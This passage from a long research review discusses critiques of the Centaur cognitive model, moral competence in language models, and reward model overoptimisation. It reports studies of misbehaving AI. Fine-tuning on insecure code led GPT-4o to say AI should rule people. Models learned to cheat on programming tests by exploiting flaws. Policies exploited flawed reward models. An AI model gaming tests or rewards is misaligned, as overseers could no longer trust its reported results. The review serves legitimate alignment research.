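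These results rule out simple memorisation, but the comparison with specialist models somewhat overstates Centaur's advantage. The specialist model in the third row did little better than guessing, which would score 33%, so it was easy to beat. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) adds that psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, whereas here one set of parameters was used for everyone. Centaur, by contrast, could pick up a person's habits from the earlier part of the session.

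Binz and colleagues also looked for signs that Centaur had become more like people internally. Its internal activity predicted brain scans of 94 people doing one of the tasks better than Llama's did. Like the accuracy of a probe, this shows that Centaur's activity contains information about the task, but not that Centaur uses that information as people do. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that language models without Centaur's training could reach similarly high agreement with brain scans. On the same task, models that had only looked up a description of the task's structure fit people's choices almost as well as Centaur did.

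### Is choice history a shortcut?

People's choices in these experiments follow patterns; for example, someone who has pressed the same key five times will probably press it again. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They found that Centaur could beat the specialist models even when the text described no task, but that in some other tasks it did worse than those models when the text left out the person's earlier choices.

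A model can predict a person's next choice from their earlier choices without learning the reason behind them. Suppose a person keeps choosing the left-hand slot machine because it has been paying out. Their earlier choices predict the next one nearly as well as the payouts do, because the payouts led to those choices too. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) points out that a repeated choice can reflect what a person has learned about rewards, a tendency to repeat regardless of rewards, or both. If people do tend to repeat themselves regardless of rewards, a model that relies on past choices is partly right about the cause.

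Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text in three ways, using the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people best:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the description of each round.
- They deleted everything except the choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, whatever else the text contained.

Centaur still beat the specialist models on all four tasks with the first and third changes, and on two tasks with only the choices left. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

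Centaur's results when given only people's choices are good evidence that history is enough to predict behaviour in some tasks. The misleading instruction is a weaker test, because Centaur's job is to predict what a person did. If the text tells someone to press J every time and then shows them pressing other keys, it is sensible to predict that they will keep ignoring the instruction. Deleting the task instructions also proves little, since a reader could work out the tree-planting task from the rounds. Centaur predicted people significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed. In *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that their work does not refute the broader programme but does enough "to shift the burden of proof".

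### Removing information one kind at a time

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a larger version of these tests on 27 experiments. Instead of Centaur, they used eight smaller models that they had trained on the same data. Besides deleting parts of the text, they replaced details with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points". The text then showed that something had appeared and that the person had won something, but not what had appeared or how much the person had won.

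They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

retention = (penalty for guessing − penalty with altered text) / (penalty for guessing − penalty with full text)

With two options, guessing costs 0.69. If a model's penalty is 0.44 with the full text and 0.48 with the altered text, its retention is 0.21/0.25, or .84. A model that does worse than guessing has a negative retention. The averages were:

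| Text the model received | Retention |
|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
| No instructions | .84 |
| Minimal instructions, vague details | −.12 |
| Minimal instructions and choices only | −.26 |

These models hardly needed the instructions, which agrees with Liu and Ding, but they did need information about what people had seen and won. Oh and Gobet accept that choice history was enough on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu examined, but it was not enough on average.

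The models may have scored low partly because the altered text was strange. They had learned from full texts, and a text full of phrases like "some points" is unlike anything in their training. High scores on altered text are easier to interpret, because a model that still predicts well without some information clearly didn't need it. A purer test would train a separate model on choices alone. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* does this and uses simulated people whose rule is known, so it can test whether a model's predictions change in the right way, and by the right amount, when the rewards in the text are replaced.

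Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier rounds. In one experiment, people repeatedly pick the odd one out of three objects, and the order of the rounds carries no information. Shuffling barely changed the trained models' predictions. In another, people choose between money now and money later, and each offer depends on the previous answer. Shuffling did change the predictions there, as it should. A model that ignored earlier rounds would pass the first test but fail the second, so the results suggest that the models use order where it matters. One experiment of each kind can't establish how general this is.

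Oh and Gobet also found that models that fit familiar experiments about equally well can differ on new ones. On familiar experiments, the eight models had nearly identical average penalties, from 0.509 to 0.537. On 18 new experiments, the penalties ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and larger models did better. All fourteen models they trained beat the best untrained language model on familiar experiments, but only three did so on new ones. Similarly, the copies of BERT agreed on ordinary sentences but disagreed on unusual ones.

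### Predicting a choice and making one

In all the tests above, the model predicts one choice at a time and is then given the person's actual choice, so its mistakes don't carry over to the next prediction. Namazova and colleagues point out that a poor model of a person can do well under these conditions. Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines for 100 rounds. The first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. The person plays the first machine, notices the swap, and switches in round 55. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice is right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. But if the same model plays by itself, it picks one machine and stays with it for all 100 rounds.

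They let Centaur play this game using its own choices. It predicted the next choice better than Llama did but adapted less well when the odds swapped, and in some runs it never switched machines. The comparison here was not with people but with a standard learning rule, which keeps an estimate V of what each machine pays and updates it after each result r:

new V = V + α(r − V)

With α at .5, as in the simulation, a win (r = 1) moves an estimate of .5 to .75, and a loss (r = 0) then moves it to .375. A player following this rule abandons a machine after a few losses. Centaur seems to have learned to predict such a player partly from the player's tendency to keep choosing the same machine.

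Namazova and colleagues found a similar gap in a task with human data. In the *horizon task*, people have either one or six choices left, and they try the less familiar option more often when they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as the specialist model, but its own choices didn't show this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported the opposite for the same task, with Centaur earning about as much as people (54.1 against 52.8 points) and exploring to a similar degree. Binz and colleagues fitted a parameter for exploration, while Namazova and colleagues counted how often Centaur chose the better option at each stage. A model could match people on the first measure but not the second, so settling the matter would require further runs with both.

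The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test requires people to discover an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur, whose training data did not include the test, made many more errors than people, both by continuing to apply an old rule after it had changed and by failing to keep applying a correct one.

### Prediction and explanation

Other critics think that better predictions would not answer their objection. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that the model lacks the most basic limits of human thought. O'Grady (2025) described some of their tests in a *Science* news article, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*. The article reports that Centaur recalled up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people commonly remember about seven. Bowers and colleagues could also prompt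 the model to give a reaction time of one millisecond. Bowers compared it to a digital clock that shows the same time as an analogue one but works entirely differently.

The memory result arises because everything in the text stays available to a language model. Psych-101 contains the choices of people, who do forget, and Centaur can learn to imitate those choices without having the limitation that produced them. This may not matter within the range of the original experiments. But a list of 256 digits is far outside that range, and there Centaur's different mechanism makes it behave differently from people.

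Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that the method could fit almost any pattern. A serious theory of memory rules out some patterns, such as memories that become easier to recall over time. A language model trained on data from imaginary people with such memories would probably predict those people too. One result from Binz and colleagues points the other way. In a game about predicting another player's moves, Centaur was right 64% of the time about human players and 35% about artificial ones, much like the people in the original study. But that result is about Centaur after training on human data, while the objection is about what the same network could have learned from other data. On that point, Orr and colleagues seem to be right.

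Binz and colleagues claimed less than some of these criticisms suggest. Their published paper presents Centaur as a tool for developing theories and describes turning it into a theory of cognition as the next step, though Orr and colleagues recall that an earlier draft made a stronger claim. Binz and colleagues also demonstrated how the tool might work, using an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts of differing reliability.

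The researchers first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in writing, to explain people's choices. It suggested that people choose the product with more positive ratings (equal weights) and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert (take-the-best). Written as a formula, this rule fitted the choices worse than Centaur did, scoring 181.7 against 72.5 (lower is better). In every choice that Centaur predicted and the formula missed, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert. Replacing the rule with a weighted average of the two strategies improved the score to 71.7, as good as Centaur's.

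Hoffman's warning also applies to the new formula, even though it is easy to read and Centaur helped to find it in a dataset of fewer than 100 people. The researchers concluded that people combine two simple rules and do not follow a weighted sum. But averaging the two rules' scores gives a weighted sum. Equal weights are 1, 1, 1 and 1, the paper's weights for take-the-best are 1, .5, .25 and .125, and an even mixture of them is 1, .75, .63 and .56. The weighted sum that the researchers rejected had weights of .9, .8, .7 and .6. One set of weights may fit the data better than the other, but the data can't show whether people were mixing two rules or adding up ratings.

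The Centaur team had not responded to Live Science's request for comment on Liu and Ding's criticisms by the time it published. The team's later work addresses one of the disputed points. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur on new tasks from a larger dataset of 208,021 people. Centaur's training still improved its predictions, by a modest average of 0.28 standard deviations. Jian-Qiao Zhu, who had co-written the paper on shortcuts, also co-wrote this one. The result is evidence that Centaur can predict behaviour in unfamiliar experiments, but it doesn't show which cues Centaur uses to do so.

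The same paper also reports that language models predicted people's choices better before post-training, the stage that turns them into assistants and often includes training on human preferences, than after it. The loss was small (0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason), but it appeared in every model family the researchers tested and was larger in newer Qwen models than in older ones. Post-training therefore rewards the answers people want from an assistant, which differ from what people would do themselves. This gives developers some reason to doubt that a chatbot will judge as a typical person would, even if people like its answers.

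### Moral answers and moral reasons

The same question arises for moral judgments, where reasons matter in their own right. In *Nature* in February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguished *moral performance* (giving morally appropriate answers) from *moral competence* (basing those answers on the morally relevant considerations). They call the difficulty of telling the two apart the *facsimile problem*. A language model is trained on a great many moral discussions, so its good answer to a familiar dilemma may copy what people usually write about it.

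Researchers can test whether a model reproduces people's reasoning or only imitates their choices by using cases where a familiar pattern suggests one judgment and the relevant consideration suggests another. For example, deceiving people for money is usually wrong, but a magician's audience has paid and agreed to be fooled. A model that objects to the magician has learned that people usually condemn deception for profit, but has missed that the audience's agreement makes it acceptable here.

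Standard test cases make this hard to detect because they tend to highlight the morally relevant facts. On such cases, six leading language models generally reasoned better than people without training in philosophy. When the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly worse than people. Tests that highlight the relevant facts can therefore overestimate a model that lacks what Dawes saw as the expert's main skill, knowing which cues to look for.

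### The same answers for different reasons

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that produce similar outputs, possibly for different reasons. Researchers can also train models on the same outputs and vary only the reason that the surrounding text implies.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The trained model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over people, while the original model gave none.

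A control experiment kept the assistant's insecure code but changed the users' requests, so that they asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. A model trained on these examples did not develop the broader misbehaviour. The same code fits an assistant willing to harm its users in the original examples and one helping a teacher in the control.

A plausible explanation is that the language model had already learned to associate such code with certain kinds of writers and motives, and that training strengthened whichever association fitted the examples. The experiment shows that learning to copy the same outputs can lead to very different behaviour elsewhere, depending on the context in which they appear, but it doesn't show that the model reasoned about motives. Recordings of people's choices usually leave out the reason, so a model that imitates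 them has to fill it in from earlier training, much as the reward models built on Llama and Gemma kept their different preferences for "freedom" and "love".

Later in 2025, Daniel Tan and colleagues turned this into a training method called *inoculation prompting*. The developer adds an instruction to show the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then removes it when people use the model. In one simple test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English without the instruction. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put little pressure on the model to use Spanish in general. The method also reduced the broad misbehaviour that comes from training on insecure code.

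Researchers at Anthropic reported a similar result for reinforcement learning in November 2025. Their models learned to cheat on programming tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests, and this led to other misbehaviour. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared.

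## What happens when a reward model meets new cases or is optimised against?

Researchers test a reward model beyond its training data in two ways. They can give it a fixed set of unfamiliar answers and count its mistakes. Or they can optimise against it, by training a policy on its scores or using it to pick the best of many answers, and then check whether the highest-scoring answers are good.

Optimising against a reward model exposes its faults more than testing it on new cases does. Suppose a reward model gives an undeserved top score to 1% of a chatbot's answers. On a fixed test set, the fault affects one answer in a hundred, but when the reward model is used to pick the best of 100 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them has an undeserved top score.

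### Unfamiliar requests

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on one kind of request and tested them on another, using 69 pairings of request types. Their main reward model used LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta.

Some pairings of training and test data covered very different subjects. After training only on Python programming problems, the reward model picked the right answer to 84% of questions about US history. Other pairings tested whether the model had learned a particular wrong lesson, and it did much worse on these. In one dataset, the request gives an instruction and mentions a reward, such as $100, for disobeying it. The reward model often favoured the disobedient answer, which is what a person who wanted the money might write. It also favoured accurate answers when the instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate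 ones.

The good result on history did not mean that the reward model had learned to check whether an answer follows the instruction. Clymer and colleagues compared the reward model with a baseline that had no preference training and always picked the answer that was more predictable to the underlying language model. Across the pairings, the two accuracies had a correlation of 0.7. The reward model agreed with the baseline on 70% of the test cases but picked the answer that followed the instruction on only 66%.

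One possible reason is that good answers in the training data were usually more predictable, so reward models learned to use predictability as a shortcut, like length. If so, they should have followed the baseline more closely when the shortcut had worked better in training, but Clymer and colleagues found only a weak relationship (a correlation of .2). They suggest that training may instead pick out qualities common in ordinary internet text, such as an agreeable manner, though they call their evidence for this weak. That explanation would fit the later finding that reward models keep some of their base models' preferences.

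Accuracy on familiar requests was also a poor guide to which training method would generalise. On the 15 hardest pairings, the standard method of adjusting the network reached 94% accuracy when trained and tested on the same kind of request, while a method based on finding a single direction in the network's internal activity reached 86%. On new kinds of request, the second method improved on the baseline about three times as much as the standard method did, but it was still near or below chance on 6 of the 15 pairings.

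Reward models newer than LLaMA-30B still have trouble when a request changes what counts as a good answer. *RMGAP* tests this with sets of four answers in different styles and a request written to suit each one. For the term "armed robbery", one request is for a precise legal definition, which suits a terse, formal answer, and another is for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers, which suits a longer, chattier one. A reward model that always scored the longer answer higher would be right on only the second request, an accuracy of 50%.

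The best scalar model averaged about 70%, scoring 73% on chat and safety but only 66% on reasoning. Progress seems slow. An older reward model averaged 64.7%, and a newer one from the same series, built on the same Llama model, averaged 68.0%.

### Behind the patient's head

Causal confusion, which de Haan and colleagues found in imitation learners, also affects reward models. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on about 52,000 comparisons each. A known formula rather than a person judged which of two attempts was better, so the researchers could measure true success. They trained one set of robots on the learned reward and another on the true one.

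| Task | Label accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In nearly every recorded attempt at the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. A good reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the reward model had learned to use the signed difference between their positions. This difference is 10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth, and −10 when the spoon is 10 cm behind it. The model gives higher scores to lower values, which works for almost all the recorded attempts but gives the highest scores to a spoon behind the patient's head.

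The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Its true reward depended only on distance from the target and effort, but the reward model also received the angles and speeds of the joints as inputs, and it had learned a positive weight for one of those speeds. Removing these irrelevant inputs greatly improved the robot's performance but only slightly improved the reward model's accuracy.

A robot might also fail because reinforcement learning didn't find the behaviour that the reward model scored highest. Tien and colleagues ruled this out by scoring both robots with the learned reward. On the reaching task, the spinning robot scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, so training had succeeded in optimising the learned reward. Some reward models with over 99% label accuracy still produced poor robots, and in some experiments performance got worse as accuracy increased.

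### Low error and a bad policy

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025). However low a reward model's average error on its training distribution, there are realistic distributions for which a policy trained against it can still do badly. A small example shows why. Suppose a chatbot gives three kinds of answer to medical questions:

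| Kind of answer | Share of training data | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Inaccurate | 49.9% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Polished but dangerous | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model is wrong only about the dangerous answers, which it overrates by 1 point each. They make up one in a thousand answers, so its average error is 0.001. A policy that maximises the score will write only dangerous answers, whose true quality is 0, whereas answers drawn from the training data average 0.5. If dangerous answers were one in a million, the average error would fall to a millionth, but the policy would be just as bad. As in the broken-leg problem, the model fails on rare cases, but here optimisation makes those cases common.

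Fluri and colleagues also proved that a low enough error guarantees a good policy if the training data include every kind of answer at least occasionally. In the example, a reward model can rank dangerous answers above accurate ones only if its average error is at least 0.0008 (a mistake of 0.8 on 0.1% of the data). But the rarer the worst answers are in the data, the smaller the error has to be, and most of the texts a language model could write will never appear in any dataset.

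The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model helps if it is strong enough. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(score/λ)

If the policy starts with the same mix as the training data, it ends up writing dangerous answers about 1.5% of the time when λ is 0.1 and 98% of the time when λ is 0.02. Fluri and colleagues showed that a penalty of this kind doesn't remove the problem in general.

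These results show what can happen, but experiments are needed to find out how often ordinary training produces a reward model with such a fault.

### Quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before its quality starts to fall. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its choices on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each small model and treated the large model's score as the true quality.

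They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. When the small reward model simply picked the best of n answers, true quality followed the formula

d(α − βd)

and with reinforcement learning it followed

d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α reflects how quickly quality rises at first, and β how much the reward model's faults reduce it. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls to zero by d = 5. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak would come at about 1,400 answers. The small reward model's score keeps rising past that point, so a developer who watched only that score would not notice that quality was falling. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula on values of n up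 to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a lower β, and more training data also helped. Policy size made little difference to when quality peaked. In these experiments, penalising divergence worked no better than stopping early, though the researchers suspected this depended on their settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the training data, where a cue that used to accompany quality no longer does. Their example is a reward model that has learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers are long enough. They favour this explanation because random errors in the scores would not explain the fall by themselves. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, both with bell-shaped distributions, with a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 0.5 for the error.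 Then, on average, 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of any increase in the score is an increase in quality, so optimisation improves quality by less than the score suggests but never lowers it. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether a reward model's mistakes are random, which a model of a judge tends to average out, or come from relying on the wrong cue.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

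Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more data helps. They again used a large reward model in place of people, this time with 70 billion parameters. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted divergence, they showed that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The number of comparisons, M, limits how much a policy can gain, because the policy can benefit only from differences that the comparisons reveal. Each new comparison is less likely to turn up an answer better than all the earlier ones. In the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, M ranged from 600 to 300,000. If the peak were exactly proportional to √log M, that 500-fold increase would raise the peak by only 40%. This formula fitted the measured peaks closely, although plain log M did nearly as well for the smallest reward models. The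 formula also implies that developers should let the permitted divergence grow only with log M. It has not yet been tested with human labels or with full policy training.

Developers can also collect comparisons on the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training into k such rounds would add β·d·log k to the final quality, so each doubling of the number of rounds would add the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining slows overoptimisation but that the gains shrink with each round.

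None of these experiments tested whether reward models share people's reasons. When one reward model supplied the labels for another, the experiments measured the gap between the two models. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out another source of failure, the gap between the labels and what people want.

### Equal accuracy, opposite results

*R-Align* connects overoptimisation with a reward model's reasoning. It compares two generative reward models, the general-purpose Qwen3-14B and the larger RRM-32B, which was trained specifically to judge answers. Their label accuracy on HelpSteer3 is 74.1% and 74.7% respectively, and they differ by less than a point on two other benchmarks.

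The researchers used each reward model to train a copy of the same policy, Qwen3-8B. For each prompt, the reward model compared the policy's answer with a fixed answer from another model, and the policy received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Answers much longer than the fixed one lost automatically. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, mathematics, coding, instruction following and conversation, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

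To look for the cause, the researchers measured *spurious correctness*, the share of a model's correct verdicts that it supports with the wrong reasons. Google's Gemini 3 Pro picked out the decisive points in a reference explanation for each comparison and checked whether the reward model had explicitly mentioned them. On HelpSteer3, spurious correctness was 40% for Qwen3-14B and 59% for RRM-32B. The paper's fidelity score, which is label accuracy multiplied by the share of correct verdicts with sound reasons, was 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 30.6% for RRM-32B.

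The paper gives an example of how a reward model's bad reasons could ruin a policy. A user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer is kind and uses bullet points, and the other is clinical and doesn't. A reward model that credits the bullet points picks the kind answer, as a person would. A policy trained against that reward model can then earn the same credit by adding bullet points to unkind answers. The researchers think something like this happened in the failed run. They infer it from the collapse and from RRM-32B's poor reasons, but did not vary individual cues to see which ones RRM-32B was rewarding.

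Across the reward models tested, label accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated .37 with the quality of the resulting policy, and the fidelity score correlated .95. On the other two benchmarks, the correlations were .38 and .22 for accuracy and .92 and .96 for fidelity.

### Training for sound reasons

The researchers also trained new reward models from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. One version earned a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. The other, R-Align, earned 1 only if the verdict was correct and a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, classified the reasons as matching the reference. Everything else was the same. The table shows each reward model's results on HelpSteer3 and the average score, over eight benchmarks, of a policy trained with it. The policy scored 53.9 before this training.

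| Reward model | Label accuracy | Spurious correctness | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

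On HelpSteer3, training the larger model on verdicts alone raised its accuracy by 1.4 points and its spurious correctness by 6.9 points. The smaller model did not follow this pattern on HelpSteer3, but both figures rose for both models on the other two benchmarks. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* similarly found that training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency, its own measure.

The policies trained with R-Align had the highest average scores with both sizes of reward model, though they did not lead on every benchmark. With the larger reward model, they beat verdict-only training by 4 to 4.5 points on the three conversation benchmarks and by 1 to 3 points on mathematics and science, but did not improve on it in coding or instruction following. With the smaller one, the R-Align policy scored 3.4 points lower on instruction following but avoided much of the decline in mathematics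 that verdict-only training caused. On problems from a 2025 competition, the policy's score fell from 67.6 to 58.3 with the verdict-only reward model and to 64.2 with R-Align.

### How much rests on one reward model

The correlations cover only seven reward models, four of which the researchers trained themselves. RRM-32B strongly affects the results because its accuracy was ordinary but the policy trained with it was very bad. For the six reward models in the table above, policy quality on HelpSteer3 correlates .81 with label accuracy and .90 with the fidelity score. On the other two benchmarks, leaving out RRM-32B gives correlations of about .65 each for accuracy, and .81 and .92 for fidelity. Fidelity is still the better predictor on all three benchmarks, but accuracy is no longer a poor predictor.

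Small differences among the six don't support the theory either. Verdict-only training lowered the larger model's fidelity score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the resulting policy was slightly better. For the smaller model, the score rose from 39.5% to 40.4%, but the policy was slightly worse. The policies differed by half a point or less, so these differences could be due to chance.

The reference reasons are another weakness. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro merged several people's comments into one explanation. The other two benchmarks had no comments, so Gemini was given the winning answer and wrote a justification for it, citing minor points such as formatting if it found no important difference. People did something similar in the choice-blindness experiments. Fidelity on those two benchmarks therefore measures agreement with Gemini's reasons rather than people's own.

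Gemini 3 Pro then graded the reward models against these references. Its own judgments received the lowest rates of spurious correctness of any model, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3 and under 2% on the other datasets. The researchers did check its grading against human grading on 53 judgments by Qwen3-14B and found good agreement (an F1 score of .90). But the measured rate depends on the method. Wang, Wang and colleagues counted flawed critiques in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, about twice the 12.4% that *R-Align* reports for the same model and dataset.

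The best evidence that sound reasons matter comes from comparing the two trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter model. They differ by less than a point in label accuracy on all three benchmarks, but by 10 points in spurious correctness on HelpSteer3, and the policy trained with R-Align did 2.1 points better on average. But the R-Align version learned from explanations written by Gemini, a much stronger model, and the verdict-only version did not. The R-Align version may have picked up some of Gemini's skill at judging, which may have helped the policy in ways that have little to do with matching people's reasons.

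If so, the skill didn't make the model's verdicts more accurate on two other benchmarks. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter R-Align model scored 72.8% on RM-Bench and 48.6% on JudgeBench. A version of Qwen3-8B that they trained on verdicts alone, using different data, scored 73.5% and 48.3%.

### The spread of the scores

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains, without referring to the models' reasoning, why equally accurate reward models produce different policies. Reinforcement learning compares the scores of answers that the policy is likely to write. If those scores are nearly equal, the policy has little to learn from, even if they rank the answers correctly.

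They measure this with the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers. They prove that the training time needed for any given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0.9, 0 and −0.9. Another scores them 0.01, 0 and −0.01, and gives more extreme scores only to answers that the policy almost never writes. Both have perfect accuracy, but the first has 8,100 times the variance, so the minimum training time is about 20 times longer with the second.

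A less accurate reward model can therefore be the better teacher, at least for a while. Razin and colleagues tested this on a small language model, with an existing reward model providing the true scores. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons. For some, most of the comparisons involved the policy's own answers, and for others, answers from other models. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. Three of the reward models had these properties:

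| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | .630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | .314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores squeezed together | .111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, one imperfect reward model worked better than the true scores. After one pass, the improvement in true quality correlated .83 with variance and −.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to including the squeezed scores. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at .94, about as high as the one *R-Align* reports for fidelity. This study also compared only seven sources of reward.

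The best reward model can also depend on the policy being trained, because a reward model may separate one policy's answers well and another's poorly. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four publicly available reward models, no single reward model was best for every policy.

Differences in reward variance might explain some of the differences among the six policies that improved in *R-Align*. The policies received a reward of +1 or −1, which has a variance of 4p(1 − p), where p is the policy's chance of winning. The variance is 1 when the policy wins half the time and 0.36 when it wins 90% of the time. Two equally accurate reward models could differ in how often they pick the policy as the winner, and so in how much the policy can learn from them. *R-Align* did not compare the reward models on this.

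Low variance doesn't explain the collapse well, however. It makes a policy improve slowly, but the policy trained with RRM-32B earned steadily more reward as its quality fell. Razin and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from slow learning and expect it when a reward model is inaccurate. They found that it tended to occur when a reward model had high accuracy on other models' answers but low accuracy on the policy's own. RRM-32B may have had this weakness, which HelpSteer3 wouldn't reveal because it doesn't test accuracy on the policy's answers. Bad reasons could cause such a weakness, but so could a lack of relevant training data. Telling these apart would require comparing reward models with the same accuracy and variance on the policy's own answers but different levels of spurious correctness.

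### Better tests of accuracy

Other researchers have tried to predict policy quality by measuring accuracy more carefully. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that accuracy on its questions is a good guide when a reward model only has to pick the best of several answers, but that good accuracy is necessary and not sufficient for reinforcement learning. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, reports that for both uses its scores track policy quality significantly better than other benchmarks do.

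Ordinary accuracy counts all of a reward model's mistakes equally, although some do no harm to the policy trained on it and a few even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These usually predict policy quality better than ordinary accuracy does, but sometimes still only weakly. If tests like these improve, developers might be able to predict a collapse in policy quality without examining the reward model's reasoning.

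Recent evidence also suggests that writing out reasons can make a reward model worse for training policies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models that reason before giving a verdict with ones that give only the verdict. The reasoning models did better on fixed test sets, but the verdict-only models mostly produced better policies. One exception was the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters, which reached a peak rating of 1048 with a reasoning model and 1013 with a verdict-only one.

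The paper suggests that reasoning models may learn to write reasons that support the right verdict on their training data but become unreliable as the policy's answers change. It presents this only as a hypothesis. The two kinds of model were also trained differently, with the verdict-only models learning from examples and the reasoning models by reinforcement learning. *R-Align* found that reinforcement learning on verdicts alone can make reasons worse, so the reasoning models' disadvantage might shrink if developers also rewarded sound reasons.

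## Would agreement in enough situations guarantee the right reasons?

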